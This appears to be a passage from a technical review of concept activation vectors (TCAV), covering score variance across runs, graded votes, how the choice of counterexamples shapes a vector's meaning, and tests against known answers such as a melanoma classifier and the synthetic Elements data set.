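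With a fixed budget of $B$ random examples, however, more runs also mean fewer examples per run. We can combine the two effects by using the fitted curve $a/N + b$ for the variance of one run, with $N = B/R$:

$$\text{Var}(T_{\text{multi}}) = \frac{1}{R}\left(\frac{aR}{B} + b\right) = \frac{a}{B} + \frac{b}{R}$$

Splitting the random examples across several runs therefore reduces only $b$, the part of the variance that more random examples don't remove. For logistic regression in layer 2 of ResNet-50, $a$ is 0.0396 and $b$ is 0.00134. With 2,000 random pictures, the standard deviation would be about 0.037 for a single run that used them all and 0.012 for the average of ten runs with 200 each. For difference of means in the film review classifier, $b$ was almost zero, so splitting wouldn't help. These figures are rough because they extrapolate from curves fitted only up to $N = 300$.

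Wenkmann and Garreau recommend using as many random examples as possible for one vector when the vector itself is what matters, for example to steer a model's output or remove a bias. For stable TCAV scores, they recommend averaging several runs of modest size. In their experiments, doubling the number of runs increased the running time by a factor of about 1.5.

### The pull toward 0.5

Averaging over runs reduces the variance of the score, but using fewer examples in each run changes its expected value. Schnoor and colleagues analyse this with a simple model in which the sensitivity of one input, for a vector learned from $N$ examples, is normally distributed with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2/N$. The sensitivity is then positive with probability $\Phi(\sqrt N \mu/\sigma)$.

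Take an input with a ratio $\mu/\sigma$ of 0.1 and a budget of 500 examples. With one vector learned from all 500, the expected vote is

$$\Phi(0.1 \times \sqrt{500}) = \Phi(2.24) \approx 0.99$$

With ten runs of 50 examples, it is

$$\Phi(0.1 \times \sqrt{50}) = \Phi(0.71) \approx 0.76$$

The true sensitivity is positive, so with unlimited examples the vote would be 1. A run with 50 examples gets the sign wrong about 24 per cent of the time, and averaging more runs doesn't correct this. A thousand such runs would average a very stable 0.76.

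The same happens to negative sensitivities, whose votes rise from 0 toward 0.5. The two errors partly cancel across a whole class. If 70 per cent of the inputs have a ratio of 0.1 and 30 per cent have −0.1, the score with unlimited examples is 0.70. Vectors learned from 500 examples give 0.69 on average, and vectors learned from 50 give 0.60. A multi-run score near 0.5 can therefore mean the concept has no consistent effect, or that each run used too few examples to detect it. Scores from studies that use different numbers of examples per run are also not directly comparable.

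### One vector with graded votes

The graded votes of *α-TCAV*, described earlier, allow the analyst to spend the whole budget on one vector. If $S_i$ is the sensitivity of input $i$ and $\tau_i$ is its standard deviation across redraws of the examples, the score for a class with $m$ inputs is

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\Phi\left(\kappa\,\frac{S_i}{\tau_i}\right)$$

The parameter $\kappa$ sets how sharply the vote changes around zero. A very large $\kappa$ reproduces the ordinary TCAV score, and a $\kappa$ near zero gives every input a vote of about 0.5. Each input needs its own $\tau_i$ because the same error in the vector matters more for some gradients than for others.

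Schnoor and colleagues single out two values of $\kappa$. The first matches the expected score of multi-run TCAV with $R$ runs:

$$\kappa^* = \frac{1}{\sqrt{R-1}}$$

We can model each run's vector as the full-budget vector plus noise. Splitting the budget into $R$ equal parts gives this noise a variance $R - 1$ times that of the full-budget vector. Given the full-budget vector, a single run therefore gives a positive sensitivity with probability $\Phi(S_i/(\sqrt{R-1}\,\tau_i))$, which is the graded vote. The score is thus the average multi-run TCAV score over the possible splits. Under the model, its variance is no larger than that of multi-run TCAV, and for a neutral input it is about a third smaller.

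The second value, $\kappa^\dagger = 1$, gives the calibrated version, in which each vote is the posterior probability that the input's true sensitivity is positive. The average vote over the class is then the expected fraction of inputs with a positive true sensitivity. This assumes a flat prior, which treats all values of the true sensitivity as equally plausible before any data are seen. If most true sensitivities are small, the probabilities are too close to 0 or 1. For example, if true sensitivities follow a normal distribution around zero with standard deviation $\tau_i$, a reported probability of 0.95 should be about 0.88.

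The table applies the formulas from *α-TCAV* to the earlier budget of 500 examples, for an input with a ratio of 0.1 and for a neutral input.

| Method | Weak positive effect: mean (standard deviation) | No effect: mean (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| One vector, yes-or-no vote | 0.99 (0.11) | 0.50 (0.50) |
| Ten runs of 50 | 0.76 (0.14) | 0.50 (0.16) |
| One vector, $\kappa^*$ = 1/3 | 0.76 (0.10) | 0.50 (0.13) |
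| One vector, $\kappa^\dagger$ = 1 | 0.94 (0.11) | 0.50 (0.29) |

Splitting the budget makes the vote for the neutral input much more stable. For the input with a weak effect, it moves the expected vote further from the truth and makes the vote slightly less stable. The score with $\kappa^*$ improves on the ten runs in both columns but has the same bias toward 0.5. Using $\kappa^\dagger$ makes the weak effect much easier to see, but it makes the vote for the neutral input less stable.

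### Whether the concept pictures count as random

The graded score depends on $\tau_i$, and $\tau_i$ depends on what the analyst imagines redrawing. For difference of means, the variance of the sensitivity has two parts. If $\sigma_C^2$ and $\sigma_R^2$ are the variances of the dot product between the input's gradient and the activations of concept and random pictures, then

$$\tau_i^2 = \frac{\sigma_C^2}{n} + \frac{\sigma_R^2}{N}$$

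An analyst can estimate both variances directly from these dot products, without computing a covariance matrix for the whole layer.

Schnoor and colleagues treat both sets of pictures as random samples. Wenkmann and Garreau treat the concept set as fixed, which removes the first term. This can completely change the result. Suppose an input has a sensitivity of 0.3, both standard deviations are 4, and there are 50 concept pictures. The votes with $\kappa^\dagger$ are:

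| Random examples | Both sets random | Concept set fixed |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.68 | 0.86 |
| 2,000 | 0.70 | 0.9996 |

The right-hand column has the same flaw as the significance tests that redraw only the counterexamples. With enough random examples, even a random concept set gives a nearly certain answer. A claim about stripes in general needs the first term, and the left-hand column shows how much uncertainty remains with 50 concept pictures.

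### Tests on bird attributes

Schnoor and colleagues tested their scores on CUB, a collection of bird photographs labelled with species and visual attributes. They froze the lower part of a ResNet-18 image classifier and trained a new upper part on the photographs three times, each with a different random seed. They examined ten attributes and ten species, with sample sizes of 40, 160 and 400. In each setting they redrew the examples 250 times and applied all the methods to the same draws. Multi-run TCAV split each draw into five equal batches, which left only 8 examples per vector at the smallest sample size.

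The results broadly agree with the theory. The score with $\kappa^*$ had the lowest variance of the four methods and stayed close to multi-run TCAV on average, while ordinary TCAV varied most. Smoothing hardly changed the ranking of concepts, and each smoothed score had a rank correlation close to 1 with its unsmoothed counterpart. An analyst who only wants to rank clearly different concepts therefore has little reason to switch to a smoothed score. The variance of every score, including ordinary TCAV, fell as the budget grew, though generally more slowly than 1/*N*. This decline is further evidence that the plateau Wenkmann and Garreau describe is not universal.

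Schnoor and colleagues judged accuracy by comparing each vote with the sign of the sensitivity under a reference vector learned from a separate, larger set of examples. They used the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the vote and the reference sign, coded as 1 or 0. A perfect method scores 0, and a constant vote of 0.5 scores 0.25. They included only inputs whose reference sensitivity was more than 2.576 standard errors from zero. This makes the reference signs more reliable, but it leaves out many of the borderline inputs for which smoothing matters most.

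The best method depended on the reference vector. The pooled reference compared all birds with an attribute to all birds without it. It may partly represent species, because some species have the attribute far more often than others. The balanced reference made the same comparison within each species and weighted the species equally. The score with $\kappa^\dagger$ did best against the pooled reference, while the more conservative $\kappa^*$ generally did better against the balanced one.

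For some of the smoothed scores, the error against the balanced reference even rose slightly with the budget. The tested vectors came from pooled examples, so more data only estimated more precisely a direction that mixed the attribute with species. Neither graded votes nor repeated runs can correct this, so a score can be stable even when its vector represents something other than its label. Schnoor and colleagues say so explicitly, and Wenkmann and Garreau likewise limit their claims to stability.

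### Choosing between the two recommendations

| | Wenkmann and Garreau | Schnoor and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Concept pictures | Fixed, reused in every run | Random, divided among the runs they compare against |
| Budget for a stable score | Several runs of modest size | One vector from all examples |
| Vote per input | Yes or no | Graded by its uncertainty |
| Main requirement | Independent random subsets | A good estimate of $\tau_i$ and roughly normal errors |

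The two papers agree that when the vector itself is the goal, it is best to compute one vector from the full budget, and that a single yes-or-no score is unreliable when many inputs are borderline. They disagree about the remedy, partly because they judge it by different standards. Wenkmann and Garreau measure only how much the score varies, and by that standard a stable 0.76 is a success. If the score is meant to estimate the fraction of inputs with a positive true sensitivity, the pull toward 0.5 is an error, and small runs look much worse.

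When the analyst can estimate $\tau_i$ well, the case for the single vector is strong, because the score with $\kappa^*$ has the same expected value as multi-run TCAV and no more variance. But the proof assumes normal errors and a known covariance, and estimating the covariance weakens the guarantee. The simple formula for $\tau_i$ applies only to difference of means, so for an SVM the analyst would have to estimate $\tau_i$ from repeated fits, which removes much of the saving. Multi-run TCAV requires neither these assumptions nor an estimate of $\tau_i$, and its results are easier to compare with published scores if the run sizes match.

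Neither paper supports a universal number of examples or runs. Wenkmann and Garreau advise choosing both numbers separately for each network, layer and implementation. An analyst can do this with a pilot that computes several scores at each of, say, 50, 100 and 200 random examples per run. If the average score moves away from 0.5 as the number of examples grows, the smaller runs had too few. If the average is steady but individual scores still vary, more runs will make the average more precise. With a standard deviation of 0.1 between runs, for example, 25 runs give the average a standard error of 0.02.

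Beyond some point, adding random pictures helps little because the small number of concept pictures limits the vector's precision. Suppose activations have the same variance, $\sigma^2$, among concept pictures as among random ones. With 50 concept pictures and 500 random ones, each entry of a difference-of-means vector has a variance of $0.022\sigma^2$. Unlimited random pictures would reduce this only to $0.020\sigma^2$, whereas 50 more concept pictures would reduce it to $0.012\sigma^2$.

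## How does the choice of counterexamples change what a vector means?

A concept vector's meaning depends on the counterexamples as much as on the concept pictures, because the vector points from one group to the other. More examples and more runs make the vector steadier but don't remove this dependence. Analysts usually name the vector after the concept pictures alone, so they call it "striped" whether they compared the striped pictures with random photographs, other textures or unstriped animals.

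### Three contrasts for one concept

A concept set for stripes might contain close-up photographs of striped cloth. These differ from random photographs in having stripes, but also in showing a flat surface that fills the frame, with no horizon, faces or furniture. A vector learned from this contrast mixes all these differences. If the counterexamples are close-ups of dotted and meshed cloth, as in relative TCAV, most of these differences disappear and the difference in pattern remains. If the counterexamples are unstriped animals, the vector points from plain to striped and also from animals to cloth.

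For difference-of-means vectors, the effect on the score is a simple subtraction. If $\mu_C$ and $\mu_N$ are the mean activations of the concept pictures and the counterexamples, the unscaled sensitivity for an input $x$ is

$$S(x) = \nabla h(x)\cdot\mu_C - \nabla h(x)\cdot\mu_N$$

For one zebra picture, the gradient of the zebra logit might have a dot product of 5 with the mean of the striped cloth. The three sets of counterexamples could then give these results:

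| Counterexamples | Gradient · counterexample mean | Sensitivity to "striped" |
|---|---|---|
| Random photographs | 3 | 2 |
| Other textures | 2 | 3 |
| Unstriped animals | 6 | −1 |

If the other zebra pictures behave the same way, "striped" scores 1, 1 and 0. All three scores are correct. The 0 means that going from an animal to a piece of cloth lowers the zebra logit more than the stripes raise it, not that stripes count against "zebra". To isolate stripes on animals, the analyst would need striped animals other than zebras in the concept set as well. If zebras were used, the vector would include everything else that distinguishes them.

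Wenkmann and Garreau use random examples as counterexamples throughout. *ConEx* (2026), which builds saliency maps from automatically discovered concepts, takes each concept's counterexamples from the other concepts, so adding or dropping one concept can change the vectors of all the others.

*Detecting the Disturbance* (2025), a study of introspection in language models, uses two kinds of counterexamples. It contrasts concrete nouns such as "dust" with 50 baseline words, which gives a vector that means roughly "dust rather than the average noun". For abstract ideas such as "betrayal", it uses 20 sentences about a contrasting concept, so the vector means roughly "betrayal rather than that other concept". If concrete and abstract concepts behave differently in such a study, the choice of counterexamples may be part of the reason.

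### Why more samples don't remove the shift

Schnoor, Tiomoko and colleagues (2025), in *Concept Activation Vectors*, derive how a difference-of-means vector $u$ depends on the two groups. With $n$ concept pictures and $N$ counterexamples, whose activations have covariances $\Sigma_C$ and $\Sigma_N$,

$$E[u] = \mu_C - \mu_N, \qquad \text{Cov}(u) = \frac{\Sigma_C}{n} + \frac{\Sigma_N}{N}$$

The sample sizes affect only the covariance. If the analyst switches to a source of counterexamples whose mean activation differs by $\delta$, the expected vector changes by $-\delta$ and the sensitivity at each input $x$ changes by $-\nabla h(x)\cdot\delta$, however many examples there are.

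We can compare this shift with sampling noise. The expected squared distance between a vector learned from the new source and the ideal vector for the old one is

$$|\delta|^2 + \frac{\text{tr}(\Sigma_C)}{n} + \frac{\text{tr}(\Sigma_N)}{N}$$

where $\Sigma_N$ now belongs to the new source. Let $\delta$ have length 3 and both traces be 400. With 50 pictures in each set, the typical distance is 5. With 5,000 counterexamples it is about 4.1, and with unlimited pictures of both kinds it is still 3. Meanwhile, repeated runs agree better and better, so the vector looks more trustworthy although it still encodes a different contrast. The 1/*N* rate that Wenkmann and Garreau prove has the same limitation, since it describes how fast a vector settles for one fixed source of random examples.

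A shift in the vector doesn't change the sensitivities if the gradient is perpendicular to $\delta$, which happens when the logit doesn't respond to whatever distinguishes the two sources. It also doesn't matter much if a few random counterexamples happen to show the concept. When a share $q$ of them look like the concept pictures and the rest have mean $\mu_0$, the expected vector is $(1-q)(\mu_C - \mu_0)$. With $q$ at 20 per cent, the expected vector points the same way but is 20 per cent shorter, so the sampling noise is larger relative to its length.

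Changing the estimator doesn't remove the dependence on counterexamples either. FastCAV, a recent method, takes the mean of the concept pictures and subtracts the mean of all the examples, including the counterexamples. Schnoor and colleagues show that with sets of equal size this gives half the difference-of-means vector. With $n$ concept pictures and $N$ counterexamples, the factor is $N/(n+N)$, so the direction is the same even when the sets are unequal. They also show that ridge regression, which fits the labels by least squares with a penalty on large weights, approaches this direction when the sets are balanced and the penalty is strong.

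The theory shows that the dependence exists but not how large it is in a typical study. Schnoor and colleagues call the choice of non-concept examples "rather arbitrary" and ask for a more systematic investigation. They also show that someone could exploit this dependence to make TCAV results misleading.

### What random counterexamples add to a vector

The average of a set of random examples has its own position in activation space, so random examples are not neutral. This matters for Nicolson and colleagues' finding that, on the synthetic Elements images, vectors for mutually exclusive colours often had negative cosine similarity. They write that the "red" vector also means "not green" and "not blue", and attribute this to how the network represents concepts that can't occur together.

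Subtracting the random mean could produce the same pattern without any such tendency in the network. Suppose the network encodes $K$ equally common colours in perpendicular directions of equal strength. Random images contain all the colours, so their mean lies in the middle of the colour means. Each colour's vector then points away from that middle, and the cosine between any two of them is

$$-\frac{1}{K-1}$$

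This similarity is −0.5 for the three colours in the simple version of Elements and −0.2 for the six in the standard version. Nicolson and colleagues also found weaker negative similarities in the version with more colours. Their vectors come from classifiers, so the numbers needn't match, but negative similarity alone is poor evidence that the network has learned that red excludes green.

### The melanoma case

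The clearest practical example comes from skin cancer. In 2023, Yan and colleagues used concept vectors with a classifier for the disease, on data that are not public. Nicolson and colleagues built a similar case from public data, using a ResNet-50 trained to recognise melanoma. Its AUC was 0.91, meaning it would rank a random melanoma above a random harmless lesion 91 per cent of the time.

The concept images came from derm7pt, a collection where experts labelled clinical features such as streaks and vascular structures. Each feature has three labels: regular (or typical), irregular (or atypical), and absent. The researchers also labelled three possible confounders by hand: rulers, dark corners and dark borders. They used 70 images per concept and 30 random seeds, which gave 30 vectors per concept.

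With random images as counterexamples, the classifiers for the medical concepts did badly, so the researchers tried images with the label "absent" instead.

| Concepts | Counterexamples | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Medical features | Random images | 50–65% |
| Medical features | Images labelled "absent" | 60–75% |
| Confounders, such as rulers | – | 80–90% |

Guessing gives 50 per cent accuracy on balanced sets, so some of the first group of vectors represented almost nothing. One likely reason for the low accuracy is that random skin images can show the feature too. If 30 per cent of them do, even a perfect detector would be marked wrong on those images and score at most 85 per cent. That limit is too high to explain accuracies of 50 to 65 per cent unless the features are very common, so the network probably also represents them poorly. Nicolson and colleagues suspect that the confounders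 did better because they are visually simpler, and note that Yan and colleagues also had lower accuracy for the medical concepts.

The two accuracies come from different tasks, so the gain from using "absent" images doesn't prove that the vectors are better. Telling regular vessels from no vessels may be easier than telling them from a mixture of everything, and that distinction isn't what a dermatologist means by "regular".

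The similarities between the vectors point to this problem. Regular and irregular vascular structures are opposites, so their vectors should be dissimilar. With "absent" counterexamples, the vector for regular structures had a cosine similarity of 0.11 with the vector for irregular structures, and zero or negative similarity with every other concept. A concept's vector was often most similar to that of its opposite. This pattern disappeared with random counterexamples. Nicolson and colleagues suspect that it arises because opposed concepts share counterexamples.

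A layer with two activations shows how that could work. Suppose the first activation increases with visible vessels and the second with their regularity. The mean activations are (2, 1) for images with regular vessels, (2, −1) for images with irregular vessels and (0, 0) for images without vessels. If half the images in a random sample have no vessels, a quarter have regular ones and a quarter have irregular ones, the sample's mean is (1, 0).

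| Counterexamples | "Regular" vector | "Irregular" vector | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absent | (2, 1) | (2, −1) | 0.6 |
| Random sample | (1, 1) | (1, −1) | 0 |
| The opposite concept | (0, 2) | (0, −2) | −1 |

Every row uses the same concept images. When the counterexamples are "absent" images, both vectors mostly encode the presence of vessels, which the two concepts share. Only the last row isolates regularity. The measured similarity was 0.11, far lower than the 0.6 in this example. It corresponds to an angle of about 84 degrees, so the real vectors were almost perpendicular, though the ranking is more informative than the exact value.

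Chance can also make vectors more similar. If two vectors use the same $N$ counterexamples, any accidental deviation in those images enters both, which adds $\text{tr}(\Sigma_N)/N$ to their expected dot product. When Nicolson and colleagues averaged similarities, they left out pairs of vectors with the same random set, which avoids this. But if every set is drawn from the same small pool of "absent" images, the sets overlap and some of the extra similarity may return.

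The TCAV scores were not qualitatively different for the two kinds of counterexamples, and for many medical concepts they agreed across layers. Irregular and atypical features scored high for the malignant class, as a dermatologist would expect. An analyst who looked only at the scores would have seen no sign of a problem and could have reported that the network judges lesions much as experts do.

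Scores can agree in this way because vectors that point in different directions may still have dot products of the same sign with the gradient. If the gradient of the malignant logit in the small example is (1, −1), the "irregular" vectors have sensitivities of 3, 2 and 2, all positive, while the "regular" vectors have sensitivities of 1, 0 and −2. So changing the counterexamples can reverse one concept's score while leaving the score of its opposite unchanged.

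Nicolson and colleagues conclude that neither set of medical vectors can produce meaningful scores. This is hard to dispute for the vectors learned against random images, whose accuracies were close to chance, but it seems a little too strong for those learned against "absent" images. Their similarities suggest a wrong label more than a useless vector, since "irregular vessels rather than no vessels" is a good contrast if the classifier can learn it. The classifier learned it only partly, with 60 to 75 per cent accuracy. Comparing irregular with regular vessels would have come closer to the clinical distinction, but the study used only random and "absent" images.

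### When the whole data set changes

In an earlier study, *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) changed the concept pictures and the counterexamples together by changing the probe data set, the labelled collection from which an analyst takes both. They studied a ResNet-18 trained on Places365 to recognise 365 kinds of scene, and learned each concept's vector once from ADE20k (19,733 images) and once from Pascal (10,103 images), both of which are part of Broden.

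They compared 32 concepts that appear in more than 1 per cent of the images. Logistic regression could detect these concepts well in either collection, with a mean AUC of 92 per cent in ADE20k and 88 per cent in Pascal. Yet the two vectors for the same concept had an average cosine similarity of only 0.08 to 0.09. Five concepts that they picked at random give an idea of the range:

| Concept | Cosine similarity of the two vectors | AUC with Pascal | AUC with ADE20k |
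|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | −0.02 | 83% | 93% |
| Bag | 0.01 | 75% | 79% |
| Pole | 0.06 | 79% | 89% |
| Box | 0.09 | 80% | 83% |
| Ceiling | 0.27 | 93% | 97% |

These similarities are very low. The two "rock" vectors are no more alike than two random directions in the layer's 512-dimensional activation space, which typically have a cosine within about 0.04 of zero.

Ramaswamy and colleagues suspect that differences between the collections are the cause. Dogs appear in 12 per cent of Pascal images but only 0.5 per cent of ADE20k images. This affects other concepts too, because roughly one in eight Pascal counterexamples for "sofa" may contain a dog, which adds a little of "no dog" to the sofa vector. The pictures also differ in style. ADE20k's bedroom pictures tend to show the whole room, while Pascal's tend to show a person or an animal on a bed, with little of the room.

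The study doesn't show how much of the difference comes from the counterexamples, as Nicolson and colleagues also point out. Some of it may not come from the data sets. Logistic regression can reach similar accuracy with quite different weights when activations are correlated, so two halves of ADE20k might also give dissimilar vectors. Comparing such halves would provide a baseline, which the paper doesn't report. It would also help to know whether a vector learned from one collection detects the concept in the other. The comparison covers only vectors in one layer of one network, and the melanoma case shows that TCAV scores can stay much the same when vectors change.

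Ramaswamy and colleagues also supported the broader finding without cosine similarities, by explaining the network's predictions with a simple model that uses only the concept labels of each image. For the same network, the most important concepts for hockey arenas were grandstand, goal, ice rink and scoreboard with ADE20k, but plaything and road with Pascal.

They advise choosing a probe data set that resembles the network's training data. To measure this resemblance, they retrained the network's last layer on the probe images to reproduce the network's original predictions. The retrained layer matched those predictions for 75.7 per cent of images in ADE20k and 63.7 per cent in Pascal, which suggests that ADE20k is closer to the training data, Places365. They admit this advice is hard to follow because few large data sets have concept labels.

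Matching the training data, even perfectly, wouldn't determine which counterexamples to use, because random photographs, other textures and unstriped animals could all come from the training set. For a claim about one attribute, it is better to use counterexamples that match the concept pictures in everything else. The *α-TCAV* bird experiments did this with a balanced reference, which compared birds with and without an attribute within each species. However, matching discards pictures without a counterpart and limits the vector to the settings where counterparts exist.

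### What to report about counterexamples

A vector's name should include both sides of the contrast, as in "striped against other textures". A reader also needs to know where the counterexamples came from, how the analyst selected them, how many there were, and whether anyone removed those that show the concept. The report should mention when several concepts share a set of counterexamples, because sharing can make their vectors look related. Publishing the pictures or their identifiers lets others repeat the test and check that nobody chose the pictures to get a particular result.

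A concept vector's accuracy also depends on the counterexamples. An analyst who learns a "striped" vector against random photographs can test it on striped and unstriped pictures of similar objects. If the accuracy falls to near one half, the vector probably encodes something other than stripes.

Scores should be computed against at least one alternative set of counterexamples, which takes little extra computation with difference of means. The analyst computes the dot product of each test picture's gradient with the mean activation of the concept pictures and with that of each candidate set. Each contrast then takes one subtraction per test picture. A report might read: "For zebras, 'striped' scored 0.90 against 500 random photographs without stripes, 0.95 against 200 close-ups of other textures, and 0.30 against 200 unstriped animals." The three scores should be reported separately, because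 their average, 0.72, doesn't correspond to any contrast that was tested.

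## Do concept vectors capture the named concept when the answer is known?

A concept vector can be stable across runs and pass a significance test but still represent something other than its label. Researchers check for this by inspecting what the vector picks out, or by building test cases in which they know what the network should use.

### Visual checks

Kim and colleagues check the vectors visually in two ways before they report any scores. First, they rank pictures by similarity to a vector. For example, pinstripes came closest to "CEO". Second, they alter a random image until it strongly activates the concept vector, as DeepDream does with neurons. They call this method empirical deep dream. They show the results for knitted texture, corgis and Siberian huskies, and conclude that the vectors do reflect their concepts.

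These checks can expose a badly wrong vector but can't confirm a good one, because every vector has a top three in a ranking and every direction yields some pattern. Kim and colleagues mention that researchers use the same technique to picture random directions, but they don't show a random vector next to the husky for comparison. The viewer also knows which animal to look for. A fairer test would ask people to match ten unlabelled patterns to ten concept names, since guessing would get only one right on average.

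Viewers may also find an image convincing without noticing that the vector represents an unwanted second concept. If a vector represents both stripes and cloth, the generated image will probably look like striped cloth, and most viewers would accept it as "striped".

### The caption experiment

Kim and colleagues compared TCAV scores with a known answer by building a data set of photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers, each with a word printed at the bottom. They trained four networks, each at a different noise level. With no noise, the word always names the class, so a network can learn to identify the class from the caption alone. At 30 per cent noise, each picture has a 30 per cent chance of carrying a random word such as "rabbit" instead. At 100 per cent, every word is random, so the captions don't help a network identify the class.

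The researchers couldn't be sure which cue each network would use, so they tested the networks on photographs without captions. If a network's accuracy stayed high, they took this as a sign that it relied on the photograph. They then learned one vector for each class's photographs and another for its captions. For the caption vectors, they used pictures in which they had randomly shuffled all the pixels outside the caption.

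For cabs, all four networks did well without captions and had high TCAV scores for the photograph. For cucumbers, accuracy without captions rose with the noise level, and so did the score for the photograph. The paper calls this a close match. It reports no results for zebras.

The cab result is weak evidence, because a method that always favoured the photograph would have matched it too. The cucumber result is more informative, because the right answer changed between networks. But it rests on only four networks, one per noise level. Four different scores unrelated to the noise would still come out in rising order one time in 24, and ordinary variation between training runs could also account for part of the trend.

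Accuracy on photographs without captions only approximates the ground truth, as the authors say. It shows whether a network can recognise a cab from the photograph alone, but a network that can do so may still follow the caption when there is one. Photographs with the wrong caption would test this. If the network classifies a cab labelled "cucumber" as a cucumber, it is following the caption. Accuracy for a single class can also mislead, because a network that can only read captions would score 100 per cent on cabs if it answered "cab" for every photograph without a caption. The networks' errors on the other classes would show whether this happened, but the paper doesn't report them.

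The same networks were used to compare TCAV with saliency maps. Fifty Amazon Mechanical Turk workers looked at maps from two saliency methods, for the networks with no noise and with 100 per cent noise, and rated how important the photograph and the caption were to each network. They answered correctly only 52 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing, and were very confident about as often when wrong as when right. The workers were not asked to interpret TCAV scores, so the experiment doesn't show that people understand TCAV better.

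### Elements and its known rules

Elements, a synthetic data set by Nicolson and colleagues, offers much tighter control. Each image shows four objects that vary in colour, shape, texture, brightness, size and position. The simple version has three colours (red, green and blue), four shapes (square, circle, triangle and plus) and three textures (spots, stripes and solid). Every combination of two or three of these properties is a class, such as "striped triangles" or "solid red squares", which makes 69 classes. An image belongs to a class if it contains at least one matching object.

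The answer is known in this design because the network can take few shortcuts. To tell striped triangles from striped squares and spotted triangles, it has to detect shape and texture together in the same object. A small convolutional network reached 99.98 per cent accuracy on new images from the standard version, which has more colours and shapes. The vectors for "stripes" and "triangle" should therefore score high for "striped triangles", while "red" should make no difference.

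In the simple version, only "stripes" and "triangle" scored high in several layers. This is a success for TCAV, and judging it didn't depend on common sense. This result doesn't show that TCAV is reliable in general, since scores for some other classes in Elements contradicted each other between layers.

### Tying "red" to "triangle"

To study entanglement, Nicolson and colleagues trained networks on three versions of the simple data set. In the first, all combinations of colour, shape and texture are equally likely. In the second, only triangles can be red, but triangles can also be green or blue. In the third, only triangles can be red and every triangle is red, so the two properties always occur together.

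They call the "red" vector entangled with "triangle" if

$$a^+ \cdot v_{\text{red}} > a^- \cdot v_{\text{red}}$$

for every image in the "triangle" concept set, with activations $a^+$, and every image in its counterexamples, with activations $a^-$. In other words, the "red" vector also works as a triangle detector. Read literally, a single exception would break the definition, so in practice the researchers compare the two distributions of dot products. In the first version, triangle images and random images had similar dot products with the "red" vector. In the other two, the random images lay lower.

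The cosine similarity between the two concept vectors followed the same order. The vectors showed no positive association in the first version and a small one in the second. In the third, their similarity was close to that between repeated vectors for the same concept.

A simplified layer shows why this happens. Let one activation measure the share of objects that are triangles and another the share that are red, and let every permitted combination of colour and shape be equally common. The "red" concept set consists of images in which all four objects are red, with shapes that occur in the data. In the second and third versions, that leaves only red triangles. The difference-of-means vectors are then:

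| Version | Mean of "red" images | Mean of random images | "Red" vector | Cosine with "triangle" vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red independent of shape | (0.25, 1) | (0.25, 0.33) | (0, 0.67) | 0 |
| Only triangles can be red | (1, 1) | (0.33, 0.11) | (0.67, 0.89) | 0.82 |
| Red and triangle always together | (1, 1) | (0.14, 0.14) | (0.86, 0.86) | 1 |

The vectors in this example become entangled because the pictures that define "red" also show triangles, even though the network keeps the two properties perfectly separate. Entangled vectors therefore don't prove that the network fails to separate the concepts. The measured similarity in the second version was small, well below 0.82. This may be because Nicolson and colleagues used trained classifiers, which can give most weight to whichever property separates the pictures more easily.

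Even a small overlap can have a large effect on a TCAV score. If a unit "red" vector is 0.2 times the "triangle" vector plus a part that doesn't affect the logit, every input's sensitivity to "red" is 0.2 times its sensitivity to "triangle". The signs are the same, so the two TCAV scores are identical.

### Did the network use red?

In the second version, "red" scored high for "striped triangles", along with "stripes" and "triangle". Nicolson and colleagues call the "red" score misleading. They argue that the network is unlikely to use red because it missed none of the 2,374 test images, out of 5,000, that contain striped triangles.

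The result rules out a network that requires red, since such a network would miss the green and blue striped triangles, but it doesn't rule out one that uses red as extra evidence for a triangle. Every red object in the test images is a triangle, so using red as evidence never causes an error, on those 2,374 images or on the rest.

Leaving texture aside, suppose two simple networks each label a single object "triangle" when the logit is above 2. Network A uses only shape, and network B also uses colour.

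| | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Logit | 4 × triangle | 4 × triangle + 3 × red |
| Errors in the second version | None | None |
| Sensitivity to "red" against random images | 2.7 | 5.3 |
| Sensitivity to "red triangles" against other triangles | 0 | 3 |
| Answer for a red square | Not a triangle | Triangle |

Both networks make no mistakes and give "red" a TCAV score of 1, but the score is misleading for network A and correct for network B. Network B is plausible because colours were easy to detect in every layer of the Elements networks, while shapes were harder to detect in an early layer, and nothing in the training data would train a network not to use the easier clue.

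The last two rows of the table suggest better tests. Relative TCAV can compare red triangles with green and blue ones, which removes shape from the contrast and uses only kinds of images the network has already seen. An analyst can also take a striped green square, repaint it red and measure the change in the "striped triangles" logit. Elements generates an image in about 0.004 seconds, so an analyst could make thousands of such pairs quickly. The paper reports neither test, so it remains unclear whether its network used red.

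In the third version, the relative comparison is impossible because there are no triangles of another colour. Only images that break the rule can separate red from triangle. Real collections often have concepts that nearly always occur together, and an analyst can't simply generate the missing combination.

### Checking expected relations

Nicolson and colleagues advise analysts to check whether the relations between concept vectors match what people know about the concepts. The melanoma vectors failed this check. The check is stricter if analysts write down the relations they expect before computing anything, because people can find a reason for almost any similarity after seeing it.

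The similarity between vectors for the same concept from different runs gives an upper reference point for comparing vectors for different concepts. If the vectors for "red" and "triangle" are almost as similar as two vectors for "red", the analyst can't attribute a score to either concept alone.

In ResNet-50, the vectors closest to "field" were "grass" and "earth", and those closest to "sidewalk" were "bicycle", "road" and "hedge". Many of the concept pictures show a hedge beside a road or path, which would explain why "hedge" is close to "sidewalk". An analyst who wants a vector for hedges alone should add pictures of hedges in other settings.

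There is no cut-off above which similarity between two concept vectors becomes a problem. Fields contain grass, so a vector for "field" with no similarity to the one for "grass" might be worse than one with some. Low similarity doesn't guarantee that a concept's score is unaffected by the other concept either, because a small overlap can be enough to give both concepts' directional derivatives the same signs. The check is most useful for finding pairs of concepts to test further. If "red" scores high and its vector resembles the one for "triangle", the next step is to compare red triangles with triangles of other colours.

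Nicolson and colleagues ran a similar check for position. In a convolutional network, each entry of a concept vector corresponds to a position in the image, so they mapped the length of the vector's entries at each position. When they learned a "stripes" vector from images with stripes only on the left, the map was strong on the left and close to zero elsewhere, which means the vector represented "stripes on the left". Maps of single vectors were often uneven by chance, but averaging over runs removed this unevenness.

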